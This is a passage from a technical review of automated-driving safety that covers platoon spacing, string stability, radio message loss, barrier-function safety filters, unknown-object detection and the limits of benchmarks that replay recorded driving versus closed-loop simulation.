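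Unequal speeds raise the minimum gap further. In *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway*, Barkai, Kreiss and colleagues (2026) studied small rail pods that may cruise at three times the speed of a pod merging ahead of them. If both vehicles can brake at rate a without delay, the follower needs a gap of (v_F² − v_L²)/(2a) plus a standstill margin, where v_F is the follower's speed and v_L is the leader's. If the follower travels at 25 m/s, the leader merges at 10 m/s and both can brake at 6 m/s², the formula gives 44 m before the margin is added. A fixed time gap of one second would give only 25 m. Barkai and colleagues add the extra distance to the target gap, and it disappears once the speeds match. Their proof that the whole platoon stays safe assumes identical vehicles and perfect radio communication.

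### String stability

In a long platoon, small speed changes can also grow as they pass from vehicle to vehicle, a problem that can't be seen in a single pair. If the leader's speed rises and falls slightly, the next vehicle responds a moment later, perhaps with a slightly larger swing. The ratio of the second swing to the first is the gain, which depends on the frequency of the disturbance. A platoon is string stable if the gain from each vehicle to the next is at most 1 at every frequency.

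With a gain of 1.1, a disturbance grows by 10 per cent at each vehicle, reaching about 2.6 times its original size after ten vehicles (1.1^10 = 2.59) and 6.7 times after twenty. A test with two or three vehicles could easily miss the problem.

A gap that grows with speed helps to damp these swings. If a follower kept a time gap T perfectly, its distance to the vehicle ahead would always equal T times its own speed. The speed difference between them would then equal T times the follower's acceleration, which gives a gain of

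1 / √(1 + (ωT)²)

where ω is 2π divided by the period of the swing. This is below 1 for every disturbance. With a one-second gap and a swing every ten seconds, the gain is 0.85, and the tenth follower moves with about a fifth of the leader's swing. At a fixed distance, perfect following has a gain of exactly 1, so the swing never fades. *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026) obtains string stability at a fixed distance by giving the vehicles different controller settings.

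Real vehicles do not follow perfectly, because engines and brakes take time to act on a command. This lag limits how short the gap can be. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) follows another vehicle using only on-board sensors, and one of its settings is how many m/s² of acceleration it applies for each m/s of speed difference. To damp a disturbance at time gap T, this setting must be at least about 1/T. If the actuator lag is L, a setting above 1/(2L) can make the late response overshoot. Both conditions can hold only if

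T > 2L

Vegamoor and colleagues trace this rule to Swaroop Darbha's 1994 doctoral thesis at Berkeley. They put the lag of passenger cars at 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, so the minimum time gap is 0.4 to 1 second, or 12 to 30 m at freeway speed. Heavy trucks may need a longer gap.

The lag can also differ from the one a controller was tuned for. Salek, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical Development and Numerical Validation of an Asymmetric Linear Bilateral Control Model*, simulated automated trucks that respond to the trucks both ahead and behind. A controller that gave the two gaps equal weight became unstable when the combined powertrain delay and lag exceeded 0.2 seconds. A version that gave more weight to the gap ahead and also aimed for a set time gap remained stable up to 0.6 seconds. A platoon tuned on one model of truck may therefore be unstable with another, even on a familiar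 road.

### Radio messages and what happens when they fail

On-board sensors cannot detect that the vehicle ahead is braking until its speed or distance has changed measurably. A radio message can report the deceleration as soon as it begins. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) uses such messages along with the on-board sensors, which allows shorter gaps between vehicles.

In *Parasitic Actuation Lag Limits the Minimum Employable Time Headway*, Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025) calculated how much shorter the time headway T can be. If the follower applies a fraction K of the acceleration reported by the vehicle ahead, with K below 1, suitable controller settings exist whenever T > 2L/(1 + K), where L is the actuation lag. Information from more vehicles ahead lowers the limit further. The following table uses their worst-case lag of 0.5 seconds and applies a total weight of 0.5 to the reported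 accelerations. The distances exclude the standstill margin.

| Information the follower uses | Minimum time gap | Distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| On-board sensors only | 1.0 s | 25 m |
| Sensors and messages from one vehicle ahead | 0.67 s | 17 m |
| From two vehicles ahead | 0.44 s | 11 m |
| From three vehicles ahead | 0.33 s | 8 m |

These are limits for string stability, and the smallest may be too short for an emergency stop. For a follower braking at 5 m/s² behind a leader braking at 6 m/s², the minimum gap was 12.9 m. According to *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026), the shortest string-stable time gap validated in an experiment is 0.25 seconds, or about 6 m at this speed.

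Lost messages take back part of the benefit. Vegamoor and colleagues found that if a share p of messages arrives, the limit becomes

T ≥ 2L / (1 + pK)

With a lag of 0.5 seconds and K = 0.4, the minimum gap is 0.71 seconds when every message arrives and 0.86 seconds when only 40 per cent do. With no messages, it is one second, the limit for sensors alone. In their simulation of six vehicles, the leader braked sharply from 25 to 16 m/s while the radio lost messages in bursts. Consistent with these limits, the spacing errors grew along the line at a gap of 0.75 seconds and shrank at 0.9 seconds.

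The proof of this formula concerns the average over many runs, so it does not guarantee the outcome of a single emergency. A burst of lost messages during the first second of hard braking can do far more harm than the same number spread over a minute. An operator also needs to know p before choosing the gap, but a tunnel, a crowded radio channel or jamming can suddenly lower p when the vehicles are already too close together for the new value.

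Lengthening the gap remains the basic remedy. *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) simulated strings of 5 to 25 vehicles with up to 60 per cent of messages lost. A longer time gap improved stability but reduced the number of vehicles the road could carry. In 2015, Jeroen Ploeg and his co-authors proposed having the following vehicle estimate the missing information until messages resume.

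Even a string-stable platoon can crash when braking and message loss coincide. In *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis*, Chen and Cetinkaya (2025) simulated ten vehicles travelling at 30 m/s, about 18 m apart. The vehicles sent messages every 0.1 seconds, but seven of every eight were lost, so each follower received an update only every 0.8 seconds. When the leader braked suddenly, several controller settings that met the string stability condition led to collisions.

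In another test, each message had an 80 per cent chance of being lost. With one pair of settings, most of the 10,000 runs kept a comfortable distance, but a few patterns of loss brought vehicles dangerously close. A test with only a handful of runs could have missed these patterns. The results show that meeting the stability condition is not enough to keep vehicles safely apart, but they do not give a crash rate for real cars, because the simulated vehicles responded slowly, with a time constant of 1.5 seconds.

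### Safety filters

Many designs add a safety filter, which is separate software that checks each command from the main controller and overrides it if the gap nears an unsafe value. *Cooperative look-ahead control for fuel-efficient and safe heavy-duty vehicle platooning* (2015) describes an early truck-platoon design that let the followers coast or brake gently until the gap reached its safety limit. When the first truck braked at 2 m/s², the limit forced only the second truck to brake, but at 3 m/s² it forced both followers to brake.

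Hammerl, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons*, use a control barrier function, a formula whose value stays at or above zero while the vehicle is in a state the designer considers safe. With their settings it is

B = s − 5 − 0.6 v_F − (v_F − v_L)² / 10

Here s is the gap in metres and the speeds are in m/s. The 5 is a standstill distance, and the next term is the distance travelled in 0.6 seconds. The last term applies only if the follower is faster than the truck ahead, and allows for losing the excess speed at 5 m/s². At a steady 25 m/s with the normal gap of 30 m, B is 10 m. If the truck ahead slows to 20 m/s before the gap has changed, B falls to 7.5 m.

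The filter runs in every control cycle, at least 20 times a second in the simulations. The main controller proposes an acceleration, and the filter calculates the range of accelerations that satisfy

B″ + k₁B′ + k₂B ≥ 0

where B′ is the rate at which B changes, B″ is the rate at which B′ changes, and k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. Far from the limit, this permits B to fall quickly. Near the limit, it permits only a slow fall. If the proposed acceleration is outside the range, the filter replaces it with the nearest value inside.

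In a simulated emergency stop by four trucks, B fell to 0.01 m but never below zero. B excludes the 5 m standstill distance and the distance travelled in 0.6 seconds, so the trucks stayed more than 5 m apart.

Hammerl and colleagues report a worse result from another test, in which the leader of eight trucks accelerated smoothly from 18 to 25 m/s. The main controller was simpler and used only the gap measured by sensors. The swings grew along the line until B reached −56.67 m, and there were collisions from the seventh truck backwards, even though the safety filter was again active. A filter can only choose among accelerations and speeds the truck can achieve, and by then none of them kept B above zero. Barkai and colleagues likewise criticize barrier methods in general for often not guaranteeing that a permitted action exists.

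The formula for B can also allow a collision when a slow vehicle merges ahead. If the follower is travelling at 25 m/s and the merging vehicle at 10 m/s, B is zero at a gap of 42.5 m, so the filter treats that gap as just safe. If both then brake to a stop at 5 m/s², the follower travels 52.5 m farther than the merging vehicle and hits it. The squared speed difference in B allows enough distance if the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, but too little if it also brakes.

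The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the trucks and the road that an unfamiliar environment can break:

| Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|
| Every truck can brake at 5 m/s² | Ice, an unusually heavy load, or brakes that have overheated on a long descent |
| The brakes and engine respond with a lag of 0.4 s | A different trailer, or a fault in the air brakes |
| The acceleration of the truck ahead arrives by radio | Interference, or a car without a radio that cuts in |
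| The road is straight and level | A 6 per cent descent, which takes about 0.6 m/s² off the braking of every truck |

If a wet patch limits one follower's braking to 3 m/s² while the truck ahead still brakes at 5 m/s², the minimum gap at 25 m/s is 42 m even with no delay, but the normal gap is 30 m. The filter would command full braking, but the truck could not deliver it. A filter that assumed 3 m/s² for every follower and 5 m/s² for every leader would cover this case, but the longer gaps would lose much of the fuel saving that is a main reason for platooning.

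### Falling back alone and in a platoon

A lone car that meets something it does not recognise can slow down early. On the wet road described above, slowing from 30 to 20 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 128 to 60 m and gives the car more time to identify the object. If it still cannot continue, it can pull over or stop. Stopping on a freeway is dangerous because other traffic may hit the car from behind, but those drivers normally have some space to brake.

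If vehicles with equal brakes drive 5 m apart in a platoon at 25 m/s, each follower must start braking within 0.2 seconds of the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it in a full stop. If the vehicles send ten messages a second, losing two in a row uses up that time. Hard braking therefore creates an emergency for the vehicles behind, even if the cause was a harmless plastic bag. If each vehicle brakes hard for no reason once in 10,000 miles, a platoon of ten has such an event about every 1,000 miles.

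*Including Follower Dynamics in Beaconing for Platooning Safety* (2025) simulated this kind of event. The vehicles drove 5 m apart until the first follower in each platoon on one lane braked at 6 m/s² to a stop. With a messaging scheme designed to account for followers' movements, the smallest gap stayed above 4 m with 120 vehicles on the road, but sometimes fell to about 3 m with 480. There were no crashes, but the result depends on working radios and on brakes that perform as expected.

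A gentler fallback is to open the gaps and continue on sensors alone, but this takes time. In the example with a lag of 0.5 seconds, the minimum time gap rises from 0.67 to 1 second when the messages stop. At 25 m/s, each follower must drop another 8.3 m behind the vehicle directly ahead, so the tenth follower must drop another 83 m behind the leader. If it travels 2 m/s slower than the leader, that takes about 42 seconds, and until then some of the gaps are too short for sensor-only driving.

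Close following also blocks the view. Ten metres behind a truck, a camera's view is mostly the back of the trailer. If the truck swerves around debris or drives over it, the follower has about 0.4 seconds at 25 m/s before it reaches the same point, far less than it needs to stop. The follower must rely on the leader to recognise the object and report it, so an omission from the leader's training data affects every vehicle in the line.

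Very short gaps may, however, make a collision within the platoon less violent. If the follower brakes at 4 m/s² and the leader at 6 m/s², with a delay of 0.1 seconds and an initial gap of 5 m, they collide at a speed difference of 4.5 m/s. With a gap of 15 m, the difference has time to grow to 7.8 m/s. An operator who lengthens the gap from 5 to 15 m because the road is unfamiliar therefore makes this collision worse, and would need a gap of 28.5 m to prevent it.

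## Experiments on recorded driving data

The stopping-distance formulas treat the delay in recognising an obstacle as a known value. Researchers usually start with recordings to measure what a network recognises in unfamiliar conditions and what path it then plans. They train the network on one set of recordings, test it on another that differs in a known way, such as the city or the weather, and compare the result with its score on recordings that resemble the training data. They must keep the test recordings out of training, because a network can partly memorise scenes it was trained on.

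Tests on recorded driving data are cheap and repeatable, and they put nobody at risk. Every planner is shown the same pedestrian at the same moment. But the tests are open-loop, so the planner's output does not affect the next image.

### Scoring a planned path

A typical planner takes camera images and outputs the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. The L2 error is the straight-line distance between a planned position and the one the human driver reached at that time. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested several end-to-end models on nuScenes, a public data set recorded in Boston and Singapore. One of the models, UniAD, had an L2 error of 0.44 m at one second ahead, 0.88 m at two seconds and 1.51 m at three, an average of 0.94 m.

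The predicted collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit another road user if everyone else moved as in the recording. UniAD's rate was 0.29 per cent. This differs from a crash rate because a car makes a new plan several times a second and can abandon a bad one before following it far.

The L2 error measures only how far the planned path is from the one the human driver took. If the driver overtook a cyclist and the planner would have waited behind, the error is large even though the plan is safe. A path half a metre to one side of the driver's has a small error but may clip the cyclist.

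NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recordings from the nuPlan data set, instead scores the consequences of the plan. It moves a simulated car along the planned path for a few seconds, without giving the network any new images, and calculates

score = (product of the penalty terms) × (weighted average of the quality terms)

The penalty terms cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. The quality terms cover progress, lane keeping, comfort and the time left before a possible collision. A zero on any penalty term makes the whole score zero. The version of the score used below ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene.

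### Changed appearance

Recordings of rain often come from different streets than recordings of sunshine, so a lower score in rain may be due to the streets. In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of appearance from the effect of location by using an image generator to repaint 2,304 NAVSIM scenes in ten styles, including heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk, motion blur and the look of a toy-like simulator. The road and the vehicles stayed where they were, so the correct path did not change.

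Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of planner. LTF calculates one path directly, DiffusionDrive gradually refines noisy candidate paths, and GTRS-Dense picks the best-scoring path from a large fixed set. The table gives their NAVSIM scores out of 100 for the original images and for five repainted styles. The last two columns cover versions that use DINOv3, a vision foundation model (a large network trained on a broad collection of images).

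| Planner | Original images | Repainted images | Original images, with DINOv3 | Repainted images, with DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 85.7 | 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 87.8 | 87.2 |

By the earlier definition of robustness, the standard planners kept between 90 and 94 per cent of their score. Of these, LTF left the drivable area more often, and its score for staying within that area fell from 92.4 to 87.5. GTRS-Dense mostly stayed on the road but made less progress, and in one repainted scene it planned to barely move.

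To build the more robust versions, Wang and colleagues replaced each planner's image-processing layers with DINOv3 and froze its parameters, so that training on driving data could not alter them. They trained only a small adapter and the planning layers, using ordinary images. Repainting the images then lowered the score by at most 1 per cent. Training the standard planners on images repainted in five other styles helped less, and their scores still fell by 3 to 5 per cent on the styles they had not been trained on.

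Freezing the network appears to matter as much as the choice of model. In a comparison using a smaller version of DINOv3, a frozen network and a fully retrained one both scored 86.4 on the original images, but on the repainted images the frozen network scored 84.5 and the retrained one 79.9. Retraining on driving data seems to make the network depend on the textures in that data.

The repainted scenes were new to the planning layers, but DINOv3's own training images probably included many of snow and dusk. A camera fault or a kind of weather that is rare in those images might reduce performance more. Repainting also changes only the pixels, not how the tyres grip or how other drivers behave.

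Fang and colleagues added artificial fog, snow and other disturbances to nuScenes images. Severe fog barely raised UniAD's predicted collision rate, from 0.29 to 0.32 per cent. Snow more than tripled the rate, to 0.97 per cent. The L2 error rose by only a quarter in snow, from 0.94 to 1.18 m, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have underestimated the danger.

### Unknown objects

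Repainted scenes contain the same objects as the originals. To test a network on objects it was never trained to recognise, researchers use out-of-distribution segmentation, in which software marks each pixel of an image as known or unknown. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) surveys the methods and their results.

The simplest method uses the confidence of an ordinary segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a class such as road, car or pavement. For each pixel the network calculates one number per class, z_1 to z_K, and converts these numbers to probabilities:

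p_c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

If the highest probability is low, the method marks the pixel as unknown. With three classes, a pixel of ordinary road might have the values 8, 1 and 1, which give a highest probability of 0.998. A pixel on a mattress might have 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5, which give 0.41.

Using a low maximum class probability to detect unfamiliar objects fails in two ways. Networks often assign high probabilities to objects that were absent from their training data, and they can assign low probabilities to familiar ones. For example, if a network has separate classes for two similar vehicles and gives both a raw score (z) of 8, neither probability can exceed 0.5, although the pixel clearly belongs to a vehicle. Using the largest z instead of the largest probability avoids the second problem but not the first.

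Some later methods train on street images with objects such as animals pasted in and labelled as unknown. Others classify whole regions instead of single pixels, or pass suspicious areas to a foundation model such as Segment Anything, which outlines them.

Researchers compare these methods with two scores. For FPR95, they set the alarm threshold so that the method marks 95 per cent of the unknown pixels, then count the percentage of ordinary pixels that it marks by mistake. The F1 score counts objects:

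F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A method that found 65 of 100 objects and raised 35 false alarms would have an F1 score of 65 per cent. The mean F1 score averages this over several thresholds.

The following results are percentages from SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark with 100 test images of unusual objects anywhere in a street scene and 327 of obstacles on the road. Lower FPR95 and higher F1 are better.

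| Method | FPR95, street scenes | Mean F1, street scenes | FPR95, road obstacles | Mean F1, road obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability (2016) | 72.0 | 5.4 | 16.6 | 6.3 |
| RPL (2023), trained with pasted objects | 7.2 | 30.2 | 0.09 | 56.7 |
| EAM (2023), which judges whole regions | 4.1 | 60.9 | 0.52 | 75.6 |
| PixOOD (2024), which uses a frozen foundation model | 54.3 | 19.8 | 0.30 | 50.8 |
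| S2M (2024), which uses Segment Anything | 1.0 | 60.4 | 0.02 | 65.0 |

Progress since 2016 has been large. In a 1920 by 1080 pixel image showing only road, an error of 16.6 per cent would be about 344,000 wrongly marked pixels, and 0.02 per cent would be about 400. PixOOD's results show that a frozen foundation model can work well for obstacles on a plain road surface but poorly in full street scenes, where it marks more than half of the ordinary pixels as unknown when it has to find 95 per cent of the unknown ones.

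The object scores are much worse than the pixel scores. Large, near objects supply most of the unknown pixels, so a method can mark 95 per cent of those pixels and still miss every small, distant object. A car at freeway speed needs to detect objects at that distance. Zhao and colleagues warn that S2M in particular may overlook very small obstacles. The test sets are also small. Even if a method found the object in all 100 street scenes, it could still miss up to 3 per cent of such objects in general, by the rule of three.

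Zhao and colleagues add that unknown objects often appear together with rain, snow or an unfamiliar setting, which makes them harder to find. A detector trained in cities may mark ordinary parts of a rural road as unknown. They also note that pasted animals may be a poor substitute for the objects found on real roads.

### A new city

In a new city, the appearance of the streets, their geometry and the behaviour of traffic all change at once. Fang and colleagues trained the end-to-end model SparseDrive only on the Boston part of nuScenes, then tested it in Boston and in three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. They also tested whether adapting the model to Singapore as the recording played improved its performance.

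| Test location | L2 error | L2 error after adaptation | Predicted collision rate | Predicted collision rate after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |

The L2 error was roughly twice as high in Singapore as in Boston, and the predicted collision rate was 10 to 51 times as high. An increase is credible, but its size is very uncertain. A rate of 0.01 per cent must come from very few predicted collisions, and rounding alone could change the ratio by half. Fang and colleagues also do not state whether they held the Boston test scenes out of training. If those scenes were used in training, the Boston figures are too low and the comparison exaggerates the effect of moving to Singapore.

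The researchers also selected the Singapore scenes with the closest interactions between road users, less than 5 per cent of the total. The unadapted model's L2 error in these scenes was 0.84 m, lower than in any of the three districts as a whole, but its predicted collision rate was 1.15 per cent, more than twice the rate in the worst district. Even a small departure from the human path can end in a collision when other vehicles are close.

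Test-time adaptation adjusts a network during use, without labelled data. For each new image, the method calculates two quantities. One is the uncertainty of the network's detections. If the network gives an object a probability q, its uncertainty is

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

which is greatest at q = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. The other is the squared distance between the position that the network recently planned for the present moment and the car's actual position now. The method then makes a small change that should reduce the sum of the two. It adjusts only 7,680 of SparseDrive's 86 million parameters and limits how far each may move from its recent average. If the change would not have brought the earlier plan closer to the car's actual position, the method undoes it.

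In One-North, this removed 36 per cent of the increase in L2 error relative to Boston and 45 per cent of the increase in predicted collisions. In Holland Village, it removed only 10 and 8 per cent, respectively.

Even these gains may not carry over to a driverless car. In a recording, the car's actual position shows where a human chose to drive, which gives the method continuous information about good driving in Singapore. A driverless car follows its own plan, so if the plan is bad and the car carries it out accurately, the planned and actual positions match and the method has no error to correct. Fang and colleagues ran a small closed-loop test, in which adaptation raised the driving scores of five models over ten simulated routes. But the test used noisy images rather than a new city, and when they tried several settings, they reported the one with the best score after adaptation.

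### Choosing an existing model or training a new one

An operator that has already trained models for several places might use the most suitable one in the next place. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Route or to Adapt?* with a planner that has four "experts", small sets of extra parameters trained for different locations. Three of these locations are in Japan (the University of Tokyo's Hongo campus, suburban Kashiwa and a university campus in Nagoya), and the fourth is a controlled test site called Shalun. The new places were a research campus, a suburban district called Ishiodai and an open park called Morikoro, all in Japan's Aichi Prefecture.

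For each test scene, the planner produced a path for the next eight seconds. The researchers measured the path's lateral offset, its greatest sideways distance from a straight line along the car's starting lane. They compared eight automatic methods of choosing an expert with a fixed rule that always used the Nagoya expert. The following table gives the average offset across the three places for the fixed rule and the seven methods tested in all three.

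| Basis for choosing the expert | Mean offset | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Always Nagoya | 13.7 m | – |
| A range of plausible paths calibrated on training scenes | 15.9 m | It could not choose, and fell back on mixing the experts by geographic distance |
| Distance from the centre of the lane | 18.3 m | It did worse in the park, with 41 m against 32 m for Nagoya |
| The planner's internal training error | 21.7 m | This error had little relation to the offset |
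| Agreement among five paths from the same expert | 22.8 m | It favoured paths with little movement |
| The same, adjusted for the size of the paths | 22.8 m | The result was identical |
| A classifier using features of the scene | 25.6 m | It assigned most new scenes to Hongo |
| The reward used to train the planner | 26.6 m | It often chose the test-site expert |

The eighth method, trained directly on measured offsets, ran only in the park. It learned to choose Nagoya almost every time and scored 32.3 m, against 31.9 m for the fixed rule. The classifier could tell the four training locations apart perfectly, but this did not help it decide which expert suited an unfamiliar place.

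Choosing better among the four experts would not have helped much. Li and colleagues calculated that always picking the expert with the lowest offset, which is possible only with hindsight, would have improved the average by 0.9 m, and by 1.3 m on a larger set of 104 scenes. None of the experts had learned what most of the new scenes required.

Distance is not a dependable guide either, although Nagoya was the nearest training location to all three new places. The Kashiwa expert did worse than the Nagoya expert in a suburb next to Kashiwa, and the Hongo expert was the worst of the four in a dense urban area closest to Hongo.

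Training on local scenes had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues retrained the planner on 20 scenes from Ishiodai and 200 from the original locations. They scored its paths for progress, comfort, safety and keeping to the route, so they needed a map but no recordings of human driving. On stretches of road outside the training scenes, the mean offset fell from 12.4 to 6.9 m. The new scenes covered only one of the three places, so the planner must have learned something that also applied in the other two.

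Including the 200 old scenes prevented most of the forgetting. When the researchers trained on the new scenes without this or a similar safeguard, the offsets in the four original locations rose by a combined 17 to 38 m, compared with 0.9 m when they included the old scenes. An operator that keeps serving its old cities would need to check for forgetting after every expansion.

Training on old scenes artificially altered to have rotated lanes, bent centre lines and missing lane edges helped in the park, which lacks the paired opposing lanes found in all the training locations. The best combination then had an offset of 11.1 m there, down from 31.9 m. In the other two places, however, the same combination was about 3 m worse than the fixed Nagoya expert.

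The size of the improvement in driving is harder to judge. The offset is measured from a straight line, so a correct path round a bend also scores badly. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that stayed perfectly in its lane for 160 m would have an offset of about 25 m. The test scenes contained no other road users, so collisions were impossible. The retrained planner covered an average of 187 m in eight seconds, or 84 km/h, which is very fast for a campus, a suburb and a park.

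### What recordings cannot show

Li and colleagues tried two adaptation methods that show how easily a planner can get a good open-loop score. One adjusted the network according to its geographic location and had an offset of about 5 m, but its paths covered only 12 m in eight seconds, little more than walking pace. The other had an offset of 3.4 m because it planned nearly the same path in every scene. Combining the two produced the lowest offset, 1.2 m, because the car moved less than 4 m, and a parked car would have had an offset of zero. Li and colleagues found the problem by also measuring the distance covered and how much the paths differed between scenes, and they withdrew the first method.

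Collision scores have a different weakness, because the other road users in a recording cannot react. If a planner brakes for a pedestrian earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind may drive through the planner's car, and the test counts a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. If the planner pulls out in front of a cyclist, the recorded cyclist continues as before, so the test does not show whether a real cyclist would have swerved or fallen.

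Tests on recordings also fail to show the compounding errors of imitation learning, so a planner may score better on recordings while becoming worse at driving. Li and colleagues found this on nuPlan when they trained a planner on three cities and tested it in a fourth. With Singapore as the unseen city, the extra training cut the open-loop offset from 8.6 to 5.6 m. In a closed-loop simulator, the same training lowered the driving score from 0.858 to 0.598 and the score for staying on the drivable area from 0.97 to 0.76. The driving score fell whichever of the four cities was unseen. The planner retrained on the 20 Ishiodai scenes has not had a closed-loop test, so it is unclear whether its lower offset means better driving.

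## Experiments in closed-loop simulation

A closed-loop simulator moves the car according to the driving system's commands, produces the camera image or list of nearby objects for the new position, and gives it to the system for the next decision. Small errors can therefore accumulate. If a planner holds a course one degree off the lane's direction at 15 m/s, the car moves 26 cm sideways every second and is about a metre from the centre after four seconds. In a test on recordings, each plan starts again from the human driver's position, so the same planner would be only 26 cm off after one second in every scene, which is a good score.

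In closed-loop driving, this drift can also set off the compounding errors of imitation learning. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared scores on recordings with closed-loop performance in several towns of CARLA, an open simulator of city driving, and found an even weaker correlation than earlier work had. Giving more weight to errors in scenes where the network was uncertain raised the correlation by 13 per cent.

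### From new towns to new situations

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) credits CARLA, released in 2017, with popularising tests in a town and weather not used in training. The NoCrash study of 2019 also varied traffic density. The imitation-trained systems it tested did much worse in new towns and bad weather, even when their results in familiar conditions looked strong.

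Newer CARLA tests have largely replaced these. CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 uses routes of about 10 km with more than 20 types of hazard, according to *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Bench2Drive has 220 shorter routes, each built around one difficult situation, and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes it as the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. But developers usually train on the same types of situation that these benchmarks contain, so a system may score highly only because it has memorised them. Several studies from 2026 change the conditions instead.

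### Changing one factor at a time

Mallak and Maalouf worked in VISTA, a simulator that builds its camera images from recordings of real drives. When the simulated car leaves the recorded path, VISTA reprojects the recorded images to the new viewpoint.

Five factors defined each environment: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. Networks were usually trained on rural roads with cars on dry summer days, then tested with one, two or three of the factors changed. Each test had 100 episodes of up to 200 steps, at 30 steps a second. An episode counted as a success if no failure ended it before the full 6.7 seconds.

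| Network | Time per decision | Mean success in changed conditions | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 7 ms | 40.4% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Vision transformer | 17 ms | 57.2% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Transformer with DINO features | 40 ms | 84.0% | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 67 ms | 86.4% | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% |
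| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 2,355 ms | 88.5% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

A convolutional network filters an image for local patterns, while a vision transformer divides it into patches and relates them to one another. Both scored perfectly in the training conditions. The last three networks add a small trained transformer to a frozen foundation model.

The foundation models brought the largest improvement, but they may be too slow. At 30 steps a second, a network has 33 ms for each decision, and none of the three models meets this limit. With BLIP-2, a car at 15 m/s would travel 35 m between decisions, more than its stopping distance on a dry street. The success figures do not seem to reflect this delay, because the simulator advances one step for each command. CLIP scored only 2 points lower than BLIP-2 and was about 35 times as fast.

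Mallak and Maalouf also calculated how much each change lowered success, averaged over the networks. Moving from rural to urban roads and from day to night each lowered it by about 31 per cent. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10 per cent, and light rain by 7 per cent. Most changes of season reduced it by 10 to 15 per cent, but going from autumn to spring reduced it by 85 per cent.

The urban and night changes together caused a loss of 29 per cent, less than either change alone. If the two losses were independent, the combined loss would be about 52 per cent (1 − 0.69 × 0.69). In contrast, going from spring to summer and from day to night together caused a loss of 81 per cent. Only networks trained on spring recordings can contribute to the 81 per cent figure, and the spring network that Mallak and Maalouf describe was one of their weaker ones, so part of the loss may come from the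 network rather than the combination of changes.

In the detailed results, the BLIP-2 network succeeded in 61 per cent of urban episodes on dry summer days, 81 per cent in rain and 85 per cent at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges visible again in cities at night. But rain and darkness are unlikely to make a street that much easier to drive on, so the recordings for each condition may simply come from different streets, some harder than others. The experiment that repainted NAVSIM scenes avoided this problem by keeping the streets the same.

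### What the training data contributed

For their main result on the amount of training data, Mallak and Maalouf report that going from 5 to 14 traces (recorded drives) raised mean success by 11.8 points, from 45.4 to 57.2 per cent. However, the 5 traces came from spring and the 14 from summer. A network trained on 5 summer traces scored 52.4 per cent, so the gain from more summer data was only 4.8 points. A network trained on a single autumn trace scored 51.5 per cent, more than the one trained on 5 spring traces.

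They also conclude that training in winter snow gives the best protection against a single change, with 98 per cent success compared with 65 per cent after summer training. But their detailed results include only one condition that differs from the snowy winter day by a single factor, the mild change from cars to animals, whereas the summer network's single changes include night and urban roads. Averaged over all changed conditions, the two networks were almost level, at 50.9 per cent for winter and 52.4 per cent for summer.

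Training on more varied data had a clearer benefit. Adding rural night drives to the BLIP-2 network's training raised its success rate on urban summer days from 60.6 to 70.1 per cent. Its success rate in the original training conditions fell only from 100 to 98.3 per cent. Adding urban daytime drives as well raised the rate on rainy urban days from 78.7 to 93.1 per cent, but lowered it on snowy rural days from 99.4 to 94.1 per cent.

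A vision transformer that received 16 successive images scored 49.2 per cent, 8 points less than the one that received a single image.

### Unfamiliar objects and behaviour

VISTA's tests mostly change how a road looks. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) instead changes what is on the road and what the car has to do about it. The paper introduces 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other has the same location and traffic with one alteration, such as a pig in place of a pedestrian. The paper tests seven trained models, including two built on vision-language models, Orion and SimLingo.

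| Model | Input | Success, standard routes | Success, altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |

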